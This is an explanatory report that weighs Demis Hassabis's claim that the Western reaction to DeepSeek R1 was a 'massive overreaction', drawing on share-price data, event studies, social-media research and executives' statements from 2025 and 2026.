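# Demis Hassabis's judgement that the January 2025 reaction to DeepSeek R1 was a "massive overreaction"

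## What Hassabis said and what DeepSeek had released

On 20 January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, Google DeepMind, said that the West's response to R1, an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had been "a massive overreaction". He was talking to the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang at Bloomberg House, the company's venue at the World Economic Forum in Davos. DeepSeek had released R1 exactly one year earlier. A week after the release, American technology shares fell sharply, and investors and politicians asked whether China had caught up with the United States at a fraction of the cost.

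The 26-minute interview dealt mostly with Google's own models, the future of work and the prospects for human-level AI, and only briefly with China. Chang said that DeepSeek had seemed "cataclysmic for the West" and that China had been quieter since, and asked Hassabis whether his view of Chinese competition had changed. He replied that it had not really changed, because he had never thought R1 was cataclysmic. He did think it was impressive, and proof that the leading Chinese companies were very capable. According to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of the interview, he named ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the most capable of them. He said such companies were "maybe only six months behind, not one or two years behind the frontier".

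He then qualified his praise. He said DeepSeek had exaggerated how little computing power it needed, since it had relied on Western models and trained on their outputs. "It wasn't sort of de novo," he said. He also said that Chinese companies were good at catching up but had yet to show that they could "innovate beyond the frontier".

Bloomberg's own newsroom treated the six-month gap as the news. Its article *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026), published the same evening, opens with the DeepMind chief's view that China is just months behind the United States, alongside a comparison of AI chips to nuclear weapons by Dario Amodei, who heads the rival laboratory Anthropic. Hassabis's view that the gap is so small is in tension with his judgement that the response to R1 was a "massive overreaction". If the best Chinese companies really were that close, the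 people who were alarmed in January 2025 were partly right, and the dispute is over how much alarm R1 justified.

### DeepSeek and R1

DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou, China, that develops large language models. These are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and, with further training, can answer questions and write computer code. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had also co-founded.

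R1 is a reasoning model. Unlike an ordinary language model, it writes out intermediate steps, sometimes pages of them, before its final answer, so it can try an approach and correct it. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had presented the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and a program scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. BGR's *Google AI Chief Says DeepSeek's $6 Million Claim Is 'Exaggerated'* described R1 as on par with o1.

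DeepSeek also released R1 as an open-weight model, meaning that it published the model's parameters, or weights, and anyone with enough hardware may download and run them free of charge. OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their best models private and sold access. Outsiders could test R1's abilities themselves, but DeepSeek did not publish its training data, and the training cost cannot be worked out from the weights alone. This is one reason why the argument over R1's abilities ended quickly while the arguments over its training cost and its reliance on other models went on.

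The cost caught investors' attention. According to *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’* (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025), DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for training, using older chips from the American company Nvidia. BGR compared this with the more than $100 million that OpenAI had spent on training GPT-4, an earlier model. The chips also mattered because the United States had restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The Standard's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to three months* noted that R1 challenged the assumption that these sanctions were holding the Chinese industry back.

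In Hassabis's answer, "compute" is the processing work, done on specialised chips, that goes into training and running a model. The frontier is the level of the most capable models available at a given time. Because the frontier moves, people usually measure a company's distance from it as a lag, meaning how long after the leader it reaches a given level of capability. A company with a six-month lag has a model that matches the best of six months ago, and it can improve quickly for years without shortening that lag. To innovate beyond the frontier, in Hassabis's phrase, means to do something no one has done before. A short lag is not evidence of such innovation, because a company can stay close by learning quickly from others.

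In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer gets some of the benefit of the rival's research without paying for it. Hassabis's remark about Western models refers to distillation, which explains why he mentioned them in the same sentence as compute. If R1 did inherit abilities from Western models, its own training bill understates what those abilities cost to create.

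### His earlier statements

Hassabis had been making most of these points for a year. On 10 February 2025, three weeks after R1 came out, he spoke to Bloomberg Television at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit in Paris. He called the idea that DeepSeek had built its system for under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading", because the company seemed to have reported only the final training round, "which is a fraction of the total cost". A final-run cost covers the chip time for the run that produced the finished model, but not the earlier experiments, the salaries or the purchase of the hardware.

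Hassabis also said that Google saw no "new silver bullet technologies" in DeepSeek's work and that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve". Developers get the same performance from less compute every year, and he appears to have meant that R1 was roughly as efficient as that trend would predict for a model of early 2025. He added that Google's Gemini models were more efficient than DeepSeek's for the performance they delivered, and said, "We just don't talk about it very much." Sun and Mackenzie report no figures to support this claim. They also note that he gave no specifics when he said that DeepSeek seemed to have distilled from Western models.

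In his Paris remarks, Hassabis also called R1 "a very impressive model" and DeepSeek's team "probably the best team that I've seen", according to BGR. In AIChief's less detailed report, *Deepseek model praised but overhyped*, he describes R1 as "the best work" from China but denies that it contained a new scientific breakthrough. Two days later, he told employees at a Google all-hands meeting that he was not worried about DeepSeek, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis ‘Calm and Confident’ About AI Strategy*. His claim at Davos that he never found R1 cataclysmic is therefore consistent with these remarks, though the earliest of them came two weeks after the fall in share prices.

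Hassabis discussed China twice within a few days in January 2026, first on the opening episode of a CNBC podcast, *The Tech Download*, which Dataconomy dates to 16 January. Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models* quotes him as saying that Chinese models might be "only a matter of months behind at this point". He doubted whether Chinese companies could come up with something "like a new transformer". The transformer is the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use. According to TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he also cited Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu as signs of Chinese progress, and attributed the lack of breakthroughs to "mindset" more than to a shortage of talent or hardware.

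Some reports confuse the CNBC podcast with the Davos interview. Telecomlive's *‘China is moving incredibly fast,’ Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis warns*, for example, places his "months behind" remark at Davos on 15 January, four days before the forum opened. CNBC's hosts, Arjun Kharpal and Steve Kovach, interviewed him in London, as Stellar Moments records. Hassabis used the phrase "massive overreaction" in the Bloomberg interview.

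Throughout the year Hassabis held that a capable team had made an impressive model, that DeepSeek's cost claims were inflated, that the model owed something to Western models, and that it contained no fundamental advance. But his argument about cost changed. In Paris he complained that DeepSeek had counted only the cost of the final run. In Davos he tied the exaggeration to the use of Western models. The two complaints need different evidence, because DeepSeek could have reported its final run accurately and still have distilled from OpenAI, or left most of its spending out of the headline figure without distilling from anyone.

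He also became more certain about distillation. In February 2025 he said DeepSeek "seems" to have relied on Western models, and by January 2026 he was saying without qualification that it had. He gave no specifics either time. His view of DeepSeek's standing also fell. He had earlier said its team was probably the best he had seen, but he later named ByteDance as the most capable in China.

Alphabet executives' estimates of their lead over China also changed. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley’s Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025) reported that Ruth Porat, the president of Google's parent company Alphabet, said at Davos in January 2025, the week of R1's release, that "we're probably a year-plus ahead in models". Porat added that the lead was not "a foregone conclusion". A year later Hassabis spoke of six months, and he named DeepSeek as the evidence that the gap was not one or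 two years. The two estimates suggest that executives at Alphabet came to speak of China as a closer competitor. They don't establish that the gap halved in twelve months, because both were offhand and neither speaker explained how they had arrived at a number.

### His position and interests

Hassabis ran a direct competitor of DeepSeek. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google for $650 million, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese essay on the laboratory's history. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 caught Google unprepared, the company merged DeepMind with its other AI group, Google Brain, and put him in charge. The merged group's Gemini models compete with DeepSeek's for users and reputation.

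He also had a strong commercial reason to say that DeepSeek's model had cost more than the reported few million dollars. In the week before the Paris interview, Alphabet announced plans for $75 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, for its cloud-computing division and for services such as Gemini. If a few million dollars could buy a model close to the frontier, shareholders might well have asked why Alphabet needed to spend $75 billion.

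His test for innovation, whether a Chinese company has produced "a new transformer", also deserves caution because it measures the company against Google's most famous invention. Several American laboratories might fail it too. At Davos he said that Google and DeepMind had together invented about 90% of the breakthroughs on which the modern AI industry relies, and he named the transformer first.

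On the other hand, Hassabis knew from experience what it takes to train a frontier model, which few of the people alarmed by R1 did. His concessions are also more persuasive than his dismissals, because the head of a laboratory has less to gain from saying that rivals are only six months behind (although a close race can help to justify heavy spending). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had different interests, since Nvidia sells chips to all sides and American export rules kept its best products out of China. He largely agreed with Hassabis that the gap was narrow, saying of the Chinese in 2025, "They're right there on AI models" (quoted by Dataconomy).

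The Huxiu essay gives another reason to take Hassabis's opinion seriously. Its author, who works at a Chinese AI laboratory, writes that much of the work there pays tribute to DeepMind or imitates it, which is close to what Hassabis says about Chinese research. But the essay also gives a reason not to treat his opinion as settled, because he has misjudged the importance of a rival's work before. The author recalls that Hassabis once thought little of language models and backed reinforcement learning, while OpenAI bet on the transformer and overtook him.

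Hassabis made every statement described here while he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He stepped down in August 2026, and Google did not replace him. According to Huxiu, he turned his attention to Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to develop drugs.

### The claims to test

The answer he gave Chang contains several claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

- The West overreacted in January 2025. Testing this takes an account of what investors, politicians and companies did, and some standard for how strong a response R1 warranted.
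- DeepSeek exaggerated how little compute it had used. The relevant evidence is what the company said its figure covered, and what it spent on everything else.
- R1 relied on Western models and learned from their outputs. Here it matters how much R1 gained from them, as well as whether it used them at all.
- The best Chinese companies were about six months behind the frontier in January 2026. Test scores and release dates bear on this, but the answer may vary with the test.
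- Chinese companies had not yet innovated beyond the frontier. Much depends on whether only a new transformer counts, or whether a cheaper way of training a known kind of model counts as well.

Whether the judgement was right also depends on two things Hassabis left out of his answer. Shares fell because investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips, so it matters whether demand for chips later fell. And because anyone could download R1, Chinese models could gain influence by spreading widely, even if they never took the lead.

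## What the reaction of January 2025 consisted of

Hassabis did not say whose reaction he meant. Between 20 and 31 January 2025, investors sold shares, Americans downloaded DeepSeek's app in large numbers, politicians warned about Chinese competition, and rival companies issued statements. These responses came on different days and some were far more alarmed than others, so "massive overreaction" may fit one but not the rest.

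### The week before the fall

DeepSeek released R1 on a Monday, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. For the rest of that week, the big AI news in the United States was about spending more. On 21 January Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture led by OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank (official transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, 2025). American shares rose that week, according to *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), an AFP report published by Fortune.

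Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, later compared share prices before and after the release. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that prices moved mainly in one trading day, between the closes of Friday 24 January and Monday 27 January, after the first figures on the app's popularity and the first outside analyses had circulated.

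DeepSeek had published the cost figure even earlier, in late December, with the base model from which it made R1. So on 27 January investors were acting on information that had been public for a week or, in the case of the cost, about a month. Over the weekend, more people had started paying attention to it.

### Share prices on 27 January

Before trading began that Monday, investors expected Nvidia to open a little over 10% down, a loss of about $350 billion (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). By the close, Nvidia had fallen 16.86% and lost $589 billion in market value, the total price of its shares (Warrick, Karaahmetovic and Kanowsly, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*).

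Nvidia's loss of almost $600 billion in market value was the largest one-day loss by any company in American history. The previous record was $279 billion, which Nvidia had set in September 2024, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Broadcom, another American company whose chips go into AI data centres, fell 17% and lost $200 billion. Nolan (2025) put the loss across all American shares at $1 trillion, so Nvidia and Broadcom accounted for nearly four-fifths of it.

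Taboga's figures for the same day's trading show how unevenly the losses fell:

| Company or index | Change between the closes of 24 and 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology companies) | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Tencent | +1.4% |
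| Meta | +1.9% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% |

Shares in the companies that equip and power data centres also fell. Oracle, a partner in Stargate, lost 14%, and the server makers Dell and Super Micro Computer each lost at least 8.7%. In Tokyo, where trading had finished hours earlier, SoftBank fell more than 8%. According to *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025), by mid-afternoon in New York, before the market closed, the power company Constellation Energy was down 20% and its competitor Vistra more than 25%. Texas Pacific Land, which owns land in West Texas where investors hoped for a rush of data-centre building, was down over 11%. All three had been among the ten best performers in the S&P 500 in 2024.

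Investors also had to consider companies' quarterly results, an upcoming Federal Reserve decision on interest rates, and Trump's threat on Sunday to impose tariffs on Colombia. Taboga uses the figures to describe what happened, without trying to separate the effect of R1 from the rest. Still, it is hard to see how interest rates or the threat to Colombia could have made Nvidia's shares fall 17% on a day when the S&P 500 lost 1.5%.

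### Why a Chinese chatbot hurt American chipmakers

The investors who sold reasoned that DeepSeek's work could lead other companies to spend less on chips. DeepSeek said it had trained the base model in two months on Nvidia's H800, a chip with reduced capabilities. If that was enough to match o1 at the reported cost, a developer might not need tens of thousands of Nvidia's newest chips at full price. DeepSeek had also published its research and weights, so others could copy its methods. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft might then order fewer chips, and the forecasts that supported the share prices of Nvidia, the server makers and the power companies would be too high.

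DeepSeek also charged far less for R1 than OpenAI charged for o1-preview, the early version of o1. The price per million tokens of output was $2.19 for R1 and $60 for o1-preview. A token is a unit of text, about three-quarters of an English word. Taboga thinks this price gap set R1 apart more than its abilities did.

The argument holds only if the training cost meant what it seemed to mean, and if companies that could build a model for less would spend less. Analysts questioned both assumptions that day.

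Some commentators worried instead that the United States might lose the race altogether. Kathleen Brooks, research director at the trading platform XTB, told AFP that China was challenging American "tech dominance", and Hetzner wrote that China might be about to overtake the United States. But the pattern of prices fits the fear about chip sales better. Meta and Amazon shares rose, although both companies compete with Chinese companies, and both buy enormous numbers of chips. A West Texas landowner's business depends much more on how many data centres Americans build than on who builds the best model. Alphabet and Microsoft are harder to classify, perhaps because cheap models would lower their costs but also undercut the models that Google and Microsoft's partner OpenAI were selling.

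### The app and the spread of attention

Over the weekend of 25 and 26 January, DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. On Monday DeepSeek limited new registrations, citing "large-scale malicious attacks" on its services. The ranking shows that many Americans wanted to try the chatbot that weekend, but not how many kept using it or whether any of them were alarmed.

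*Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (2026), by Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, shows in more detail how attention spread on one social network. The researchers found users through "starter packs", lists of recommended accounts that Bluesky users compile on a theme. They sorted these users into 17 groups, six related to AI and eleven to academic disciplines, with between 277 and 3,535 members each. They collected every post from 1 January to 1 March 2025 in which a member mentioned DeepSeek.

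They wanted to know whether people began posting because of the news itself or because accounts they followed were already posting. To separate the two they adapted a model from epidemiology. A user who has not yet mentioned DeepSeek starts to do so at the rate

β·e + μ

where e is the number of accounts the user follows that are currently posting about it, β is the strength of their influence, and μ is the rate at which people start for outside reasons, such as a news report. A user counts as active for 24 hours after each post. The researchers estimated μ for 27 January from users who followed nobody then posting about DeepSeek, since those users could not have picked the subject up from their own network.

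They also calculated a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease:

R₀ = (β/γ)·λ

Here γ is the rate at which users drop the subject, and λ measures how strongly the pattern of who follows whom amplifies it. If R₀ is above 1, talk about DeepSeek can grow within a group without further news, while below 1 it dies away unless outside events keep it going.

Activity rose slightly in the groups closest to AI (AI researchers, people with a general interest in AI, computer scientists and engineers) soon after R1 came out on 20 January. The other groups stayed mostly quiet for another week. Activity peaked on about 28 January (1.3 to 1.6 days after the start of 27 January) in ten of the eleven groups that had enough repeated posting for a reliable estimate. The eleventh group, pro-AI activists, peaked more than a day later. This matches Taboga's account of a delayed market reaction,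 with specialists noticing the model and nearly everyone else noticing the sell-off and the app.

The strength of the response varied widely by field. About 21% of the general AI group posted about DeepSeek during the 59 days, compared with 9.7% of the computer scientists, 5.1% of the economists and 0.4% of the marine biologists. On 27 January, outside news raised the rate at which people joined the discussion to 19 times its usual level among AI researchers and 505 times among sociologists and anthropologists. The figure for AI researchers may be low because they had already been discussing DeepSeek.

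Groups that responded strongly to the news did not always go on to discuss it much among themselves. Activists for and against AI responded almost equally to the news, at 112 and 110 times the usual rate, but R₀ was 1.81 among those for AI and 1.08 among those against it. Economists had the second-largest response to the news of any group with reliable results, yet their R₀ was only 1.03, so they seem to have reacted to the headlines with little further discussion.

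The burst was also short. Huynh and colleagues tracked mentions of five families of AI models until August 2026, and the launch of R1 produced the highest weekly peak for any of them. Mentions of DeepSeek then dropped to a low level and never approached that peak again. Chang's remark to Hassabis that China had been quieter since R1 is true at least of what these people talked about.

Starter packs favour prominent accounts, so the groups do not represent Bluesky as a whole or the wider public. The model also tends to count people who return to the subject as new participants. A more basic problem for judging overreaction is that a search for the word "deepseek" finds posts mocking the panic as well as posts spreading it.

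### "Sputnik" and the "wake-up call"

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the most quoted comparison. On Sunday 26 January he posted, "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 had shocked Americans who took their technical lead for granted. On 24 January the entrepreneur Neal Khosla had claimed, without giving evidence, that DeepSeek was a Chinese state operation and was faking its low costs to make American AI unprofitable.

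Venture capitalists had invested heavily in American laboratories on the theory that building large language models took many engineers and vast numbers of chips. Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025), in *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning*, wrote that DeepSeek had upended this theory. Their headline quoted a description of the episode as "a gut check".

Trump responded on Monday evening, after the markets had closed. According to the official transcript, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025), he said the release of DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries". He also called a cheaper method "a positive" several times, because American companies could use it too and would spend less for the same result. He doubted the story, saying "nobody really knows" if it was true. Overall, his remarks were closer to encouragement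 than to alarm. House Speaker Mike Johnson was more critical of China that day, according to Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025).

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that R1 showed the race would be "very competitive" and added, "I'm confident in the U.S. but we can't be complacent." He also defended Trump's decision the week before to cancel Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety.

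### What the rival companies said

On the afternoon of its record loss, Nvidia issued a statement calling R1 "an excellent AI advancement" and saying that DeepSeek had used chips that complied with American export controls. The company also argued that running such models takes large numbers of its chips. A reasoning model does much of its computation while answering, so by this argument R1 was a reason to buy more Nvidia chips.

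Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted late the same evening that R1 was "an impressive model", particularly for its price, and that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor", as quoted in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025). He promised that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models" and would bring some releases forward. He also appeared to reject the idea that future advances would cost less, according to The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*.

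Two days later Microsoft and Meta reported their quarterly results, and analysts asked both about DeepSeek. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that DeepSeek had "some real innovations" (Microsoft, 2025). He argued that people use more AI when prices fall, and called this "all good news" for a company that sells computing. He also said that software improvements had been making each new generation of models more than ten times cheaper to run for the same performance. Microsoft added R1 to its model catalogue that day, nine days after the release.

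Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said it was "probably too early" for a strong opinion on what R1 meant for capital expenditure, though he would bet that heavy spending remained an advantage, according to the call transcript (Meta, 2025). Meta kept its plan to spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025. Zuckerberg also said that DeepSeek had done "a number of novel things" that Meta was "still digesting", and that Meta hoped to adopt some of them. His stated worry was about influence, because he expected one open-source standard to prevail worldwide and thought it important for the United States that the standard be American.

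These four companies did not sound panicked in public, although Fortune (2025) wrote that week of an "industry-wide panic". They praised the model, and neither Microsoft nor Meta cut its spending. All four had shareholders or investors to reassure, so their calm is weak evidence of what their executives privately thought. But if Hassabis was talking about his fellow chief executives, their public statements show little sign of an overreaction.

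### Those who called it an overreaction at the time

On the day of the fall, about a year before Hassabis gave his verdict in January 2026, analysts at the broker Bernstein called the market's reaction overblown. They reasoned that even if DeepSeek had cut the cost of a given level of performance tenfold, the cost of current models was rising about tenfold every year and could not keep rising that fast without such savings. They expected demand for AI to absorb any computing capacity that DeepSeek's methods freed up.

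Analysts at another broker, Cantor, wrote that the fear of a peak in chip spending was "farthest from the truth" and that the industry would end up wanting more computing power. They recommended buying Nvidia shares. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities, whom McKenna describes as one of Wall Street's best-known technology optimists, also saw a chance to buy, but for a different reason. He thought that no large American company would build its AI systems on DeepSeek, and that launching a good chatbot was far easier than building the infrastructure for AI in general. Ives was defending a position he already held, and he could be wrong about DeepSeek's customers even if Bernstein was right about chips.

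The Sputnik comparison was also used optimistically. On 31 January Alex Rampell, a partner at Andreessen's firm, published *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025). Rampell wrote that Sputnik "just 'beeped'", but that the fright led the government to fund a crash programme in technology, and that Americans walked on the Moon twelve years later.

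## What counts as an overreaction and what share prices show

Calling a response an overreaction means comparing it with the response that would have been right. De Bondt and Thaler (1985) made this point at the start of *Does the Stock Market Overreact?*, which became a standard paper on the subject. They judged beliefs against Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Under this rule, the revised estimate still depends partly on how likely something seemed before the news. Psychologists had found that people tend to give recent information too much weight and earlier information too little.

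Hassabis's phrase could refer to opinions or to prices. An opinion is an overreaction if someone holds it more strongly than the evidence warrants, and a price change is an overreaction if it is larger than the news warrants. One can happen without the other. Someone who concluded in January 2025 that Chinese laboratories had almost caught up with American ones may have been right even if Nvidia's shares fell too far, because a strong Chinese competitor does not by itself reduce the number of chips that data centres need.

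Opinions are harder to check than share prices, which are at least numbers that people had money at stake on. Andreessen gave no probability or date when he called R1 a "Sputnik moment", so it is hard to say what later event would have proved him wrong.

### The usual test

If investors push a price too far, it should later move back. De Bondt and Thaler therefore predicted that shares with extreme losses would later do well, shares with extreme gains would later do badly, and the largest movements would reverse the most.

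De Bondt and Thaler used monthly returns on the New York Stock Exchange from 1926 to 1982. At the end of each of 16 three-year periods, they ranked companies by how far their shares had beaten or trailed the market. They then followed the 35 best ("winners") and the 35 worst ("losers") for another three years. On average, the losers beat the market by 19.6% over those years, while the winners trailed it by about 5%. Most of the gap opened in the second and third years. Much of it also opened in January, which they could not fully explain.

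This test fits the DeepSeek episode badly. The losers in the study had done poorly for three years, whereas Nvidia fell for a day. When De Bondt and Thaler chose winners and losers on a single year's returns, they found no reversal, and the losers fell a further 7.6 percentage points behind the winners over the next twelve months. Nvidia's shares had also risen severalfold in the three years before R1, so it would probably have been among the winners, and the possible overreaction would be that earlier rise.

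The study also averages over hundreds of cases. One company's recovery could come from a reversal, from unrelated good news or from luck.

### What a 17% fall implied

A simple example shows why recovery proves less than it seems to. Suppose that on 27 January investors began to fear one particular bad outcome, in which technology companies turned out to need far fewer chips and Nvidia lost half its value. Suppose also that they had not considered this before, and that otherwise Nvidia would be worth what it had been on Friday. The price should then fall by the probability of the bad outcome multiplied by the loss it would cause:

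0.17 = p × 0.5, so p = 0.34

On these assumptions, a 17% fall means investors saw about a one-in-three chance of the bad outcome. This estimate depends heavily on how bad they thought that outcome would be. If they thought it would cut Nvidia's value by 80%, the same fall implies a chance of about one in five. If they thought it would cut it by 30%, the chance rises to more than one in two.

If the bad outcome never happens, a share that fell from $100 on Friday to $83 on Monday goes back to $100, a gain of 20%. Investors who had judged the odds perfectly would expect this about two times in three. The recovery therefore does not show that one in three was too high an estimate of the chance of the bad outcome, just as a dry afternoon does not discredit a forecast of a one-in-three chance of rain.

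The recovery is weak evidence against the sellers' estimate. A sceptic who put the chance at 5% gave a 95% probability to what happened, while the sellers gave it 66%. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic's estimate is therefore about 1.4 times as credible, relative to the sellers', as it was before. Anyone who found the sellers' estimate plausible in January 2025 could still find it plausible afterwards.

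Real investors considered many possible outcomes, and some may have sold simply because they were less sure what Nvidia was worth. But the example matches how some of them spoke. Vey-Sern Ling, a managing director at the private bank Union Bancaire Privée, told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek could "potentially derail the investment case for the entire AI supply chain". Ling was describing a risk, and a share price can fall a long way because of a risk that most investors don't expect to happen.

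### What investors could have known on 27 January

A better argument that the price fell too far is that the evidence against the bad outcome was already public when investors sold.

Some of the evidence that the reaction was excessive was available at the time. DeepSeek's December report on the base model, which Taboga cites, excluded earlier research and trial runs from the training cost, so careful readers would have known that the figure was not the full cost of developing a frontier model. OpenAI and SoftBank had announced Stargate six days before share prices fell, and analysts at Bernstein called the reaction overblown on the day of the fall.

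All this makes one in three look high, but the fear wasn't foolish. DeepSeek's report did not give the cost of the excluded work, and according to Taboga, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a detailed challenge to DeepSeek's cost claims on 31 January. Stargate's backers had made their plans before they could have studied R1, and they could change them. Microsoft and Meta did not report their results until 29 January. On 28 January, according to Axios' *The AI double take* (2025), analysts were still watching for signs that the largest chip buyers would "dial back" their spending. Bernstein's argument that demand would absorb the savings was also a forecast, even if it turned out well.

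An investor could therefore have dismissed the story of a $6 million frontier model and still thought disappointing chip sales had become more likely.

Most of the bad news was public before 27 January, and only the app's popularity and the first outside analyses of R1 were new that weekend. The analyses were real evidence because they independently confirmed that the model was good. The app's popularity was weaker evidence for a fall in Nvidia's price, since a popular chatbot needs more chips to serve its users. The size of the fall doesn't show whether investors overreacted on the Monday or were late to react to a model that justified a large fall.

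Tuesday's trading is more revealing. Nvidia's shares recovered part of the loss, but Axios reported that they were still down by more than 10% for the week. In the example above, a 10% fall implies a one-in-five chance of the bad outcome, compared with one in three the day before. Investors had received some reassurance by then, including statements from Nvidia and OpenAI, but no new figures on chip orders. It is hard to see how both prices could have been right. Confino's *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (2025), published that afternoon, has "Market reaction is overdone" in its headline.

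The rebound is the best evidence in Nvidia's share price that Monday's sellers overreacted. But if Tuesday's price was correct, at most about two-fifths of the fall was excessive, and the rest was a reasonable response to R1. Tuesday's price may also have been too low. Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, later wrote that markets had concluded "somewhat prematurely" that DeepSeek undermined the case for heavy investment in computing. That criticism is much milder than Hassabis's and fits the evidence of those two days better.

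### Nvidia's price in 2025 and 2026

Hassabis gave his verdict when share prices favoured it. A week later, on the anniversary of the fall, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares had risen 58% since the sell-off. If the rise is measured from the close on 27 January 2025, the shares were about 31% above their price before the fall. The article quoted Hassabis's "massive overreaction" and called the idea that AI had become much easier and cheaper to develop "largely a mirage so far". Eric Diton, president of the investment firm Wealth Alliance, said the fear that Nvidia would be unable to sell its expensive chips was "just obviously not true".

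Looking back on the year, Allen Bond, a portfolio manager at Jensen Investment Management, thought instead that DeepSeek had shown companies could use AI effectively without always having the fastest and newest chips. He called the result an evolution. On his account, R1 did reveal something new about the industry, even though Nvidia prospered.

The 58% rise reflects many other things that moved the price during those twelve months. In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on most imports, and his administration tightened the rules on selling Nvidia's chips to China. Both worried investors in chip companies for reasons unrelated to the cost of training R1. Nvidia's growing sales and the largest technology companies' plans to spend still more on data centres pushed the price up.

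But in December 2026, almost two years after R1, Nvidia was worth less than before the DeepSeek fall. During trading on 4 December, its shares were down 9.14% at $136.81, according to *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. That valued the company at $3.30 trillion. If the $589 billion it lost in January 2025 was 17% of its value, it had been worth nearly $3.5 trillion before the fall.

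Dow Jones' *Nvidia Shares Extend Losses as Accounts, Huang Future in Focus* (2026) attributes the fall in Nvidia's shares to a scandal over Jensen Huang's personal conduct, a delay to the company's quarterly accounts, and a broader sell-off in AI shares, not to DeepSeek. Nvidia had lost about $2.4 trillion in market value since its peak in October, and on 7 December the shares slipped further, to around $131.40. Concern about excessive spending on AI may have contributed to the broader sell-off, but Huang's conduct and the delayed accounts have no bearing on whether investors misjudged R1.

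Nvidia's share price in 2026 doesn't show whether the sellers of January 2025 were right, because by then it depended on too much else. They would seem badly wrong judged by the price in January 2026, but might seem roughly right judged by the price that December.

### Event studies of the fall

Economists have a standard method for separating one piece of news from everything else that moves a share. In an event study, a researcher first estimates how a company's shares usually move with the market, using a period before the news. The abnormal return is the part of a later price change that this relation does not explain:

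AR = R − (α + β·Rₘ)

R is the return on the company's shares on a given day, and Rₘ is the return on the whole market. β measures how strongly the shares usually follow the market, and α is their usual return on a day when the market's return is zero. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window, the days around the news.

The preliminary paper *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) applied a fuller version of this model to American companies between 21 and 28 January 2025. This version also allows for the usual differences in returns between large and small companies and between cheap and expensive shares. Zhao counted how often each company mentioned generative AI in investor calls during 2023 and 2024 to find companies that might use AI in their business. The main comparison therefore leaves out those that make models or supply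 the hardware.

The 733 companies that had discussed generative AI gained about 1.2% relative to the others, or roughly $200 billion in total. The gain was larger among companies short of money and among those with secrets to protect. That makes sense because the model was free and companies could use it without sending data to OpenAI. Model makers and their hardware suppliers had an average cumulative abnormal return of −4.6%.

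These results do not look like blind panic, because investors sold the companies that cheap AI might hurt and bought the ones it might help. If the buyers had overreacted, their gains should have disappeared afterwards, but Zhao found that the shares kept rising relative to the others over the following month. This check covers only the companies that stood to gain, so it cannot show whether the people who sold Nvidia overreacted.

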